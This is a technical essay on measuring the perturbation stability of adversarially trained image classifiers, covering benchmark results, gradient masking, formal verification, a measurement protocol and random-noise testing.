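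Yang and colleagues conclude that the more robust methods generally produce smoother networks. Their results fit this pattern overall, but the constant predicts S poorly in individual cases. Gradient regularisation and TRADES at λ = 1 have nearly the same constant, 28.5 and 28.0, yet S is at most 40.6% for the first and at least 43.7% for the second. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of ImageNet's classes, the TRADES network at λ = 1 has a constant 2.4 times as large as that of the network with gradient regularisation (2,145 against 887), yet its S is higher, at least 79.9% compared with at most 73.6%. Larger margins in the TRADES network could explain this, but Yang and colleagues did not report margins.

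### Is the real trade-off between accuracy and stability?

The MNIST results of Yang and colleagues test the claim more precisely, because S can be bounded tightly when a network makes few mistakes. In the larger of their two networks, raising λ from 1 to 6 left A practically unchanged, at 99.58% and 99.59%, but raised S from at most 98.52% to at least 98.73%. This means that at least 21 more of the 10,000 test images kept their label.

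In the smaller network, the same increase in λ lowered A from 99.26% to 97.54% and S from at least 96.60% to at most 96.14%. A larger λ can therefore reduce S in a real network, as the constructed example with two possible networks suggested, even when the empirical Lipschitz constant falls, here from 9.69 to 2.87. Accuracy on the training images also fell, to 97.50%, so the network may have been too small to satisfy the stronger penalty and still classify as well. The differences in S are small and the tables do not include the spread between runs, but A and S did not move in opposite directions in either network.

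Changes other than λ can improve both A and R. For TRADES at λ = 3 on SVHN, dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised A from 91.85% to 94.10% and R from 54.37% to 62.41%. The range of S moved from 54.4–62.5% to 62.4–68.3%, so S almost certainly rose as well. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised A by 1.7 points but slightly lowered R.

These results, like the loss-difference runs in Wu and colleagues' own grid, count against calling this the real trade-off.

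They also claim that R is a consequence of A and S, but A and S only restrict R to a range, from A + S − 1 to the smaller of A and S. With A = 85% and S = 70%, R can be anywhere from 55% to 70%. R seemed to follow from A and S in their experiments because most errors were stable, which kept R close to the lower limit.

### The leading entries on RobustBench

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary networks and reports that the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 was still from 2024. The leading CIFAR-10 entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, is a network with 94 layers and width 16, trained with 300 million generated images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. *VanillaBench* ranks a modified version of the same network first, with R = 75.28%, but that ranking uses only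 AutoAttack, and RobustBench lists a stronger attack that lowers the figure to 73.10%.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) provides tables of downloadable models for the other datasets. Its ImageNet table uses a perturbation half as large.

| Dataset | ε | A | R | Range of S | R/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.7–80.0% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 42.7–67.4% | 56.7% |
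| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 59.7–81.1% | 75.9% |

Measuring S directly on CIFAR-10 would now add little, since the range is only 6.3 points wide. On ImageNet the range is 21.4 points, and S could be higher or lower than on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher R than the ImageNet entry. Its large vision transformer, trained on the web-scale DataComp-1B dataset, exceeded the previous record by 11.4 points.

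Extra data has helped a great deal. RobustBench has five CIFAR-10 entries that share a basic architecture, with 70 layers and width 16, but were trained on different data.

| Data beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | A | R | Range of S | R/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 57.1–71.9% | 67.0% |
| Additional real images | 91.10% | 65.87% | 65.9–74.8% | 72.3% |
| 1 million generated images | 88.54% | 64.20% | 64.2–75.7% | 72.5% |
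| 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% | 66.1–77.4% | 74.5% |
| 50 million images from better generators | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.7–77.4% | 75.8% |

From the first row to the last, A rises by 8 points and R/A by almost 9. S almost certainly rises too, because its ranges in those two rows overlap by little more than a point. The rows come from four papers with different training recipes, so the gains cannot all be attributed to data. The first two rows are the best matched because both come from Gowal and colleagues, and between them A and R/A each rise by more than 5 points.

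However, more generated images do not always improve both A and R/A. Going from 1 million to 100 million images hardly changed A in these large networks. In the corresponding entries for an 18-layer network, A rises from 83.53% to 87.35% but R/A falls from 67.8% to 67.0%.

Bunzel finds that robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, and that the gap on ImageNet is 8.5 points. The best robust models nonetheless come close to the accuracy of some ordinary ones. RobustBench's reference network, trained without adversarial examples, has A = 94.78% and R = 0, so its S is at most 5.2%. The leading robust entry is 1.1 points less accurate than that network and has an S of at least 73.7%, though it is much larger and was trained on far more images.

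### Other ways to summarise stability

R/A excludes stable errors, so it is better than S for measuring how well correct predictions withstand an attack. Its complement, 1 − R/A, is the attack success rate among correctly classified inputs. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead defines attack success rate as the share of all inputs whose label changes, which is 1 − S. It uses this definition because R depends on how accurate a model was before the attack.

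S also has that dependence, and the two definitions can rank the same networks differently. In Wu and colleagues' TRADES runs at λ = 6, the width-1 network looks harder to attack than the width-10 network when the measure includes all images, but easier when it includes only correctly classified ones.

The mean distance to a label change, which von Berg and colleagues call class stability, has a simple relation to S. Writing S(ε) for the stability at size ε,

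mean distance to a label change = ∫ S(ε) dε, from ε = 0 upwards,

because an input at distance d adds to the stable share at every ε below d and at none above it. The mean distance is therefore the area under the whole stability curve, while S is the height of the curve at one point. A few inputs with very distant label changes can raise the area without affecting S at the ε of interest.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the area under the accuracy curve, counted only while accuracy stays above the level at which the classifier is usable. With that level set at 70%, a network trained against perturbations of Euclidean size 0.5 scored higher than networks trained against larger ones. On a similar measure without the cut-off, the networks trained against larger perturbations would have scored higher, because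 their additional accuracy lay below 70%.

The robust ratio measures the stability of a classifier's output probabilities instead of its labels. *Is it the model or the metric* (Lyu, Jin and Das, 2024) defines it as the share of inputs for which no permitted perturbation changes the output probability by more than a chosen bound b. The paper compares three networks that detect faked faces and reports similar robust accuracies but different robust ratios, depending on the bound.

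An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Two models each assign 100 inputs to one of two classes, and ε is eight brightness levels.

- Model 1 classifies 80 inputs correctly, 60 of them stably, and 18 of its 20 errors are stable. Its labels change at a distance of 10 levels for stable inputs and 2 for unstable ones. An attack lowers the probability of the predicted label by 0.2 on every input.
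- Model 2 classifies 90 inputs correctly, 63 of them stably, and 5 of its 10 errors are stable. Its labels change at 14 levels for stable inputs and 6 for unstable ones. An attack lowers the probability by only 0.05.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 60% | 63% | 2 |
| S | 78% | 68% | 1 |
| R/A | 75% | 70% | 1 |
| Attack success rate among correct inputs | 25% | 30% | 1 |
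| Mean distance to a label change | 8.2 levels | 11.4 levels | 2 |
| Robust ratio, b = 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 2 |

Model 2 reaches a robust ratio of 100% even though 32 of its labels change. This can happen if the probability on those inputs falls from 0.52 to 0.47, for example. With a bound slightly above 0.2, both models would score 100%. For someone who only needs correct answers under attack at this ε, R is the relevant row and Model 2 is the better choice. S and R/A help explain where its failures come from.

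### Differences between classes

All these summaries also average over classes. Yang and colleagues warn that overall test accuracy can conceal failures in a class that makes up only a small part of the data. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, study this problem in adversarial training, and point out that an attacker can deliberately target the rare classes. They define the robust risk separately for each class and calculate how far the overall figure departs from one that weights every class equally. For two classes, where the rare one has share q, the difference is

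(1/2 − q) · (robust risk of the rare class − robust risk of the common class).

If the rare class makes up 10% of the data and has a robust error of 80%, while the other class has a robust error of 30%, the overall robust error is 35%. Weighting the classes equally raises it by (0.5 − 0.1) × (80 − 30) = 20 points, to 55%.

Such a difference may not show up in S, even when a tester reports S for each class. The following invented figures split the same two robust errors into natural error (1 − A) and boundary error (A − R).

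| Class | Share of data | Natural error | Boundary error | R | Stable errors | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 7% | 77% |
| Rare | 10% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 15% | 20% | 65% | 11.8% | 76.8% |

S is almost the same in the two classes, although R is 70% for the common class and only 20% for the rare one. The boundary errors are equal, so the difference in R comes entirely from natural error. Most rare inputs receive the wrong label and keep it under attack, so they still count towards S. Conditional stability, R/A, is 78% for the common class and 50% for the rare one.

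This pattern is plausible for a network that favours common classes, because it may assign inputs from rare classes to a common class with high confidence. Unequal robustness also has causes other than class imbalance. Zhang, Guo and colleagues note that some classes are harder to learn than others even when the dataset has equal numbers of each. Their method trains with a different perturbation size for each class, so a tester would need to measure S at more than one ε, as with *Robust Alignment*.

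## Tests with stronger attacks and formal verification

Most of the values of perturbation stability (S) given so far come from PGD. They are upper bounds because PGD can miss a perturbation that changes the label. The tightness of such a bound depends on the strength of the attack, as Djilani and colleagues note for robust accuracy (R). A formal verifier gives a lower bound on S, equal to the share of inputs for which it proves that no permitted perturbation can change the label.

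### Reporting an interval

Running an attack and a verifier on the same inputs sorts them into three groups: those whose label the attack changed, those the verifier proved stable, and those on which both failed. Take again the classifier from the first example, with 80 correct and 20 wrong predictions out of 100. Its true R is 50% and its true S is 62%, but a tester does not know this. The results might look like this:

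| | Label changed | Proved stable | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 40 | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 31 | 49 | 20 | 100 |

S lies between 49%, the share of inputs proved stable, and 69%, the share the attack failed to change. R, computed from the first row alone, lies between 40% and 55%. A tester who ran only the attack would count all 20 undecided inputs as stable and report S = 69%.

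The results in *FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a verifier for attacks that may change at most ε pixels, provide a real example. For a network of 512 neurons, the paper lists 100 correctly classified images and a smaller number of "candidates" for proof, presumably the images whose classification an attack had failed to change. R and S are equal here because the sample contains no misclassified images. If this reading of "candidates" is correct, the intervals are as follows.

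| ε (pixels) | Candidates | Proved by *FocusBranch* | Proved by a competing verifier | Interval for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57 | 38 | 26 | 38–57% |
| 6 | 46 | 20 | 10 | 20–46% |

The competing verifier proved 10 to 12 fewer images stable on the same network, so a low lower bound may reflect the limits of the verifier more than the instability of the network. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 3, neither tool could prove any of the five candidates stable. The number of proofs can also vary between runs. On another network, *FocusBranch* produced 15 proofs in the first run and 18 in the second, while its competitor produced 18 and then 12. Every proof remains valid, so a tester can pool the proofs from all runs.

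Intervals prove that one model is more stable than another only when the first model's lower bound exceeds the second's upper bound. A difference between the upper bounds alone is not enough, because the attack may have produced a tighter bound for one model than for the other.

### How a verifier proves that a label cannot change

Calzavara and colleagues give a small example in their work on verifiable learning, with three decision trees that vote on a label. An input's first feature is 11, and an attacker can change it by at most 2, so it stays between 9 and 13. The first tree can switch its vote only if the value falls to 10 or below, and the second only if it rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. No single value switches both of the first two trees, so any attack leaves at least two of the three votes unchanged, and the input is stable.

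The cruder analysis in *Beyond Robustness*, an earlier paper by Calzavara and colleagues, would not find this proof if applied to the whole range at once. It can certify a majority vote over a range of inputs if more than half of the trees each give one fixed answer throughout the range, but between 9 and 13 only the third tree does. If the range is split at 11, both halves pass the check, because only the first tree can change its answer in the lower half and only the second in the upper half. This proves the whole range stable. Verifiers for neural networks use the same idea, called branch-and-bound.

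The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of trees, and exact verification is NP-complete for general ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this problem by training "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees differ by more than twice the maximum perturbation. No perturbation can then push one feature across thresholds in two trees, so a verifier can examine each tree separately and combine the results quickly. Their algorithm checks correctness first and then calls a separate stability routine. Calling that routine on every input with its predicted label, whether or not the label is correct, would give S exactly.

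*Beyond Robustness* also describes how to compute, without test data, a region of the input space where an ensemble is provably stable. The share of test inputs that are inside the region and classified correctly is a lower bound on R. The share inside the region, whether or not they are classified correctly, is a lower bound on S and needs no labels. Even an exact value of R or S depends on which inputs the tester drew. In the paper's example, the same tree has an R of 70% on one test set and 40% on a similar one. If the true S is 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 random inputs and 0.5 with 10,000.

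For a neural network, the verifier must show that the score of the predicted class stays above every other score throughout the perturbation set. Bound propagation does this layer by layer. At each layer it calculates a simple region, such as a box, that contains every value the layer can produce. Suppose the margin between two classes is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

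One of the two ReLU terms is always zero, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and the label cannot change. A verifier that uses boxes bounds each term separately, between 0 and 1. This allows both to be 1 at once, so the verifier's lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and it cannot prove that the label is stable.

This looseness can be severe for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. If a box encloses a ball, its corners are farther from the centre than the ball's surface by a factor of the square root of the number of dimensions, which is ten for a layer of 100 units. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead track how each weight matrix rotates and stretches the region. On five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods,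 and by 27 to 63.5 points with branch-and-bound. Because the networks were the same, the earlier bounds had been too low by at least that much. Verified accuracy counts only correctly classified inputs, so it is a lower bound on R. Since R never exceeds S, it is also a valid lower bound on S, though possibly a very low one.

Larger perturbations widen the interval. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes that every bound from this family of methods must become loose once ε is large enough, because the exact problem is NP-hard. It also points out that verification is needed only where an attack has failed, so it makes sense to run the attack first.

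An attack's failure to change an input's label does not prove that the input is stable. *E-Globe* (2026) compares PGD's estimates of the smallest margin with exact values on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The estimates were often more than 0.2 too high even when PGD had found a label change, and PGD provided no valid bound when it had found none. The overestimates do not affect S, which depends only on whether the label changes, but inputs for which PGD finds no change remain undecided.

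### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the model's gradients are useless to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says that a defence masks its gradients if they do not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Masking leaves the decision boundary close to the data but stops the gradient from leading to it, whereas a model becomes more stable when the boundary moves further away. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, so a model can be partly more stable and partly masked.

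Multiplying a network's scores by a large number is enough to make PGD fail. Suppose the predicted class of a two-class network leads by 5. The other class then has a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability. Multiplying all scores by 100 raises the lead to 500 and lowers the probability to about 10 to the power −217, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then gets a gradient of zero and stays where it started. The multiplication changes no predicted labels, so the true S stays the same, but S under PGD can rise to nearly 100%.

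Other causes of gradient masking include operations without a usable derivative and randomness at test time, according to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021). *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models that are differentiable throughout, so checking for such components is not enough to rule masking out.

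Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retested a defence that its developers had tested with AutoAttack. The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of the network with a function called CrossMax. The researchers strengthened the attack step by step on 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack | R on CIFAR-10 | R on CIFAR-100 |
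|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also: compute the attack on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also: average gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also: more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second strong attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, S is between 61.8% and 72.9% by AutoAttack's figures, and between 10.9% and 22.0% by the final figures. The model was the same throughout, so the first estimate was too high by about 40 points or more. Before the last round of adjustments, removing CrossMax while computing the attack made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that CrossMax had been hiding the gradients rather than making predictions stable.

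A simple test of the attack would have revealed the problem. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the final layer so that every input had a nearby input with a different label, but the original attack found the label change in only 60% of cases.

Strong attacks can also have faults. An earlier version of the same study ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the end of the previous one, so the total could far exceed ε. A label change outside the perturbation set is not evidence about S, and counting it makes the estimate of S too low. The corrected version saves the perturbed images and checks them with a separate program.

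Several checks that take less computation help to detect masking. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should normally succeed more often than one that does not. Another check is to raise ε until the perturbation set contains every image. The true S is then zero for any classifier that is not constant, because the set around each input includes an image with another label. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, applied this check to robust accuracy. One iterative attack still left R at 16% with ε = 255/255, which can only mean that the attack failed.

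### Gains measured with PGD alone

Wu and colleagues reported S only under PGD, but they also tested R with three other attacks. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) tries to reduce the difference between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the nearest point where the predicted label changes. Square uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. The table gives the change in R, in percentage points, when λ rises from 6 to 18 in their TRADES networks on CIFAR-10.

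| Width | PGD | C&W | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.47 | −1.31 | −3.24 |
| 5 | +0.71 | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.48 |
| 10 | +2.06 | +0.55 | +1.38 | +0.40 |

The larger λ compares most favourably under PGD at every width. At width 5, it gives a gain under PGD but a loss under C&W and Square. One possible reason is that TRADES uses PGD steps during training, so a stronger penalty gives extra protection against similar searches and less against others.

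The two smallest gains at width 10, 0.40 and 0.55 points, may be due to variation between training runs. In the main grid, R under PGD varied by ±0.39 points between runs at λ = 6, only slightly less than these gains. The published spreads for these tests, at most 0.10 points, come from repeating the attack and do not include variation between training runs.

Correct predictions seem to become more stable at width 10. Natural accuracy (A) fell by 2.7 points between λ = 6 and λ = 18, so fewer images could count towards R. Over the same range, R divided by A from the main grid rose by 4.6 points under PGD, 3.7 under FAB, 2.8 under C&W and 2.7 under Square. PGD probably overstates the effect.

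The size of the rise in S is harder to establish. In the main grid, S rose by 4.8 points under PGD. Stable errors account for 2.5 of those points, and they have been tested only with PGD. If their contribution were the same under the other attacks, S would rise by about 3.9 points under FAB, 3.1 under C&W and 2.9 under Square, and most of each rise would come from these errors. A gain of one or two points in S, measured only with PGD, is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

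The same tests raise a mild concern about PGD, because on CIFAR-100 Square left a lower R than PGD for all nine networks. This should not happen if PGD is a strong attack. But C&W, which also follows gradients, beat Square in every case, so the gradients were evidently useful and the weakness seems to lie in the loss that PGD maximised.

Under AutoAttack, the Width Adjusted Regularization of Wu and colleagues still had a higher R than TRADES at width 10 (54.73% against 53.08%), so masking is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ, though, because the TRADES figure comes from a public leaderboard and is for a network trained with a different learning-rate schedule. Running AutoAttack on Wu and colleagues' own network at λ = 6 would have been a better comparison. They published no value of S under AutoAttack.

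### Which label to attack

Standard PGD raises the loss for the true label. This is the right aim for a correctly classified input, where the true and predicted labels are the same, but not for a misclassified one. Suppose a network predicts "cat" for an image of a dog, with the probabilities below, and two perturbations are permitted.

| | Cat | Deer | Dog (true) | Loss for "dog" | Loss for "cat" |
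|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| Perturbation 1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Perturbation 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.78 |

When a network misclassifies an input, an attack on the true label may select a perturbation that only makes the network more confident in its mistake, and the tester then records a stable error. An attack on the predicted label can find a different perturbation that changes the label, which shows that the input is unstable. With only two classes, an attack that lowers the probability of the true class can never change a wrong label, because the label changes only if that probability rises.

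Wu and colleagues adapted published code for PGD, TRADES and robust self-training, but they do not state which loss they used to measure S. If the attack raised the loss for the true label, that choice may partly explain why such a large share of misclassified images appeared stable. This explanation does not apply if they used the TRADES search, which raises the KL divergence and needs no label.

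One can still work out which of their conclusions depend on it. If q is the share of misclassified inputs that are stable, then

S = R + q · (1 − A).

For TRADES at λ = 6, this gives 47.81 + 23.74q per cent for width 1 and 54.18 + 15.10q per cent for width 10, which are equal at q = 0.74. Wu and colleagues' figures imply a q of 0.91 for width 1 and 0.87 for width 10, so the wide network has a lower S. If an attack on the predicted label brought q below 0.74 in both networks, the wide network would be more stable. Their conclusion about width under TRADES therefore depends on how well the attack tested the misclassified examples. With ordinary adversarial training at λ = 1, the order would change only if q fell below 0.26, which is much less likely.

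The effect of λ is less sensitive to q. If q is the same in both networks, raising λ from 6 to 18 at width 10 changes S by 2.25 + 2.69q points, so S rises for every possible q.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended this remedy before the measure was introduced, but for a different reason. It suggested replacing the true label with the model's most likely label when testing robustness, because networks trained on one-step attacks had learned to infer the true label from the perturbation and classified attacked images better than clean ones.

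Attacking the predicted label instead of the true one takes one line of code. The PGD function in Torchattacks, a software library, raises the loss for whatever labels the user supplies, so a tester can pass in the network's predictions. The same run can also provide R, but only if the tester requires the original prediction to be correct. According to the notes to *pytorch adversarial training*, a code repository whose tests attack the predicted label, this method can raise the robustness score when the original prediction was wrong. The attack may push a misclassified image into its true class, and a program that checks only the final label would count that image as robust.

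### A measurement protocol

The following procedure avoids the problems described above.

1. Fix the inputs, the norm and several values of ε before testing. Record the predicted label of each unperturbed input and, if true labels are available, whether it is correct. If the classifier uses randomness, define its prediction as the most common label over many draws.
2. Attack the predicted label of every input, including the misclassified ones. Programs that skip errors will treat all inputs alike if the tester supplies the predicted labels as if they were true.
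3. Use several kinds of attack, including one based on differences between scores and one without gradients, and restart each from different random points. If one run has a 20% chance of finding an existing label change, ten independent runs miss it only 11% of the time.
4. Count an input as unstable if any attack succeeds. Taking the lowest overall score among the attacks is not enough, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs.
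5. Save every successful x'. Check with a separate program that it lies within the perturbation set, has valid pixel values and receives a different label.
6. Test the attack. S should fall towards zero as ε becomes very large, and more steps should never make the attack weaker overall. If the model has unusual components, adapt the attack to them instead of relying on AutoAttack alone.
7. Run a verifier on the inputs that survive, if one can handle the model. Otherwise report S as an upper bound and name the attacks.
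8. Give the numbers of changed, proved and undecided inputs separately for correct and wrong predictions at each ε. Repeat the tests on several trained networks when comparing training methods, since repeating only the attack leaves out the variation between training runs.

For large networks, step 7 is often impossible, and the lower bound is then zero. Separate counts are still useful because they show whether a reported gain in S comes from correct predictions or errors.

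## Tests with random noise

Attacks and verifiers both deal with the worst permitted perturbation. A tester can instead add random noise to an input many times and count how often the label changes. This takes one line of code and no gradients, but it measures a different property, because a classifier can keep its labels under almost all random noise and still have a perturbation stability (S) near zero.

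### Surviving noise and surviving attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, define both properties. Their "ε-stable" inputs are the ones that S counts, with ε as a Euclidean distance. A classifier is "ε-stable with confidence υ" at x if a perturbation of length up to ε, drawn at random from a chosen distribution, leaves the label unchanged with probability at least υ. Stable inputs keep their label under every random draw from the perturbation set, so the average survival rate under such noise is never lower than S, but it can be far higher. (The average change in output that Zhu and colleagues use also involves random perturbations, but it tracks scores and not labels.)

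A linear classifier shows how large the gap between random and adversarial perturbations can be. If an image lies at Euclidean distance a from the flat boundary between two classes, an attacker can change its label with a perturbation barely longer than a, pointing straight at the boundary. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every value has a total length of about σ · √3,072, or 55σ. Only the noise component towards the boundary affects the label, and its standard deviation is just σ. The label therefore changes with probability Φ(−a/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

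| Length of the noise | a/σ | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a | 5.5 | 1.5 in 100 million |
| 20 times a | 2.8 | 0.28% |
| 55 times a | 1.0 | 16% |

With noise ten times as long as the successful attack, 2,000 random draws would have about a 0.003% chance of finding a label change.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that this scaling also holds for slightly curved boundaries. Random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of dimensions. If an attacker can search a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m). When d is 3,072, searching a 31-dimensional subspace lowers the factor from 55 to 10, so even a very restricted search is much stronger than noise.

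Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) showed in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that for other norms the factor depends on the classifier. Under the maximum norm, it is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length, apart from constants. This ratio is about 44 for random weights in 3,072 dimensions, but 1 if the classifier uses only one pixel, in which case noise is about as effective as an attack.

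### Seemingly stable classifiers

Sutton and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a classifier can be accurate and resistant to noise but still vulnerable to attack. Two classes fill overlapping balls of radius 1 whose centres are close together, and the boundary is the plane midway between the centres. Suppose that the centres are 0.1 apart and the points are spread evenly in 3,072 dimensions. With so many dimensions, nearly every point has almost the same coordinate as its centre along the line joining the two centres, so it lies about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. A normal approximation gives an accuracy of about 99.7%. A perturbation of length 0.15 can change practically any label, so S is close to zero at that size, but a random perturbation of the same length changes only about one label in 1,000.

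This result depends on the small gap between the points and the boundary. In a second model, the classes are two halves of one ball and meet at the boundary with no gap. The same random perturbation changes about 4.7% of the labels in this model, and that share does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Testing with noise reveals instability only when, for many inputs, the distance to the boundary is much smaller than the length of the noise vector.

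They trained a separate small network to distinguish each pair of classes in three datasets, and used two ready-made networks for ImageNet. They attacked each correctly classified image along a single gradient direction, trying 256 lengths up to 5, and recorded the shortest that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of that length. The table gives test results, with medians over pairs of neighbouring classes for the first three datasets. The noise rows give the share of successfully attacked images whose label changed under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations.

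| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% |
| Attack succeeded | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Noise at 2 times the attack | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | not tested |
| Noise at 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | not tested |
| Noise at 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

Individual draws change the label much less often than these shares suggest. With noise ten times the size of the attack, 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the label of one cat picture, and 4 changed the label of an aeroplane picture. The low figure for ImageNet fits the theory, since its images have 49 times as many pixel values as those in CIFAR-10.

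The CIFAR-10 figure of 40.6% fits less well. For a flat boundary, the paper's theorem limits the chance per draw to about one in 10 million at this noise level, so 2,000 draws should succeed for at most about 0.02% of images. Part of the reason is probably that the attack follows only one direction, so it can overestimate the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were five-eighths of the recorded length, a flat boundary would give about 41%. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

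Training with noise did not remove the vulnerability. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.5 to each pixel value during training lowered mean test accuracy over the nine pairs of neighbouring classes from 93.3% to 88.6%. The share of correctly classified images whose classification the attack could change rose slightly, from 90.0% to 93.3%.

### PRBench

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare training methods by their "probabilistic robustness", the chance that a correctly classified image keeps its label under random noise. They average this over the correctly classified test images, so it corresponds to R/A, not S. They exclude misclassified images because, they argue, being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness, and they corrected an earlier evaluation program that had included them.

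The benchmark covers 229 networks. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy copies of images, and some used CVaR, which draws 20 noisy copies of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The adversarial methods include PGD training, TRADES and MART. CLP and ALP both penalise the squared difference between the outputs for the original and attacked images, but CLP adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on the original image, while ALP adds it to the ordinary loss on the attacked image. KL-PGD finds adversarial examples the same way as TRADES but trains on the ordinary loss for those examples. AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several attacks and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of wrong labels.

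The table shows their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. R is the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and R/A is calculated from the published figures. The last two columns give survival under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value. The lower limit is close to the usual ε of 8/255, and the higher one is about four times as large.

| Training | A | R | R/A | Survival, 0.03 | Survival, 0.12 |
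|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 51% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 51% | 99.6% | 94.7% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 55% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| MART | 82.3% | 46.9% | 57% | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 59% | 99.6% | 94.6% |
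| CLP | 81.5% | 49.1% | 60% | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.4% | 65% | 99.3% | 93.2% |

The ordinary network kept 97.6% of its correct labels under the smaller noise but none under attack. Training on noise improved only the first figure, whereas adversarial training improved both. Testing with PGD alone can also overstate robustness, since CVaR's robust accuracy was 33% under 20 PGD steps but zero under C&W.

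The seven methods that use attacks in training rank in almost opposite orders by survival under noise and by R/A. AT-PR has the highest survival and the lowest R/A, and ALP is the reverse. A tester who chose among these networks by noise alone would therefore have picked the one most vulnerable to attack. However, the seven survival rates differ by only 0.4 points at the smaller noise level and 2.2 at the larger one, so their order might change with new training runs.

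Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. They acknowledge that adversarial training lowers natural accuracy. Under random noise, this loss can outweigh the gain in resistance. Multiplying A by survival gives the share of all test images that are classified correctly and stay correct under noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is 93.3% for training on uniform noise and 83.5% for adversarial training with PGD. At 0.12, PGD training reaches 79.5% and training on uniform noise 66.4%, but training on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6%. Someone who expects only random noise therefore has good reason not to use adversarial training.

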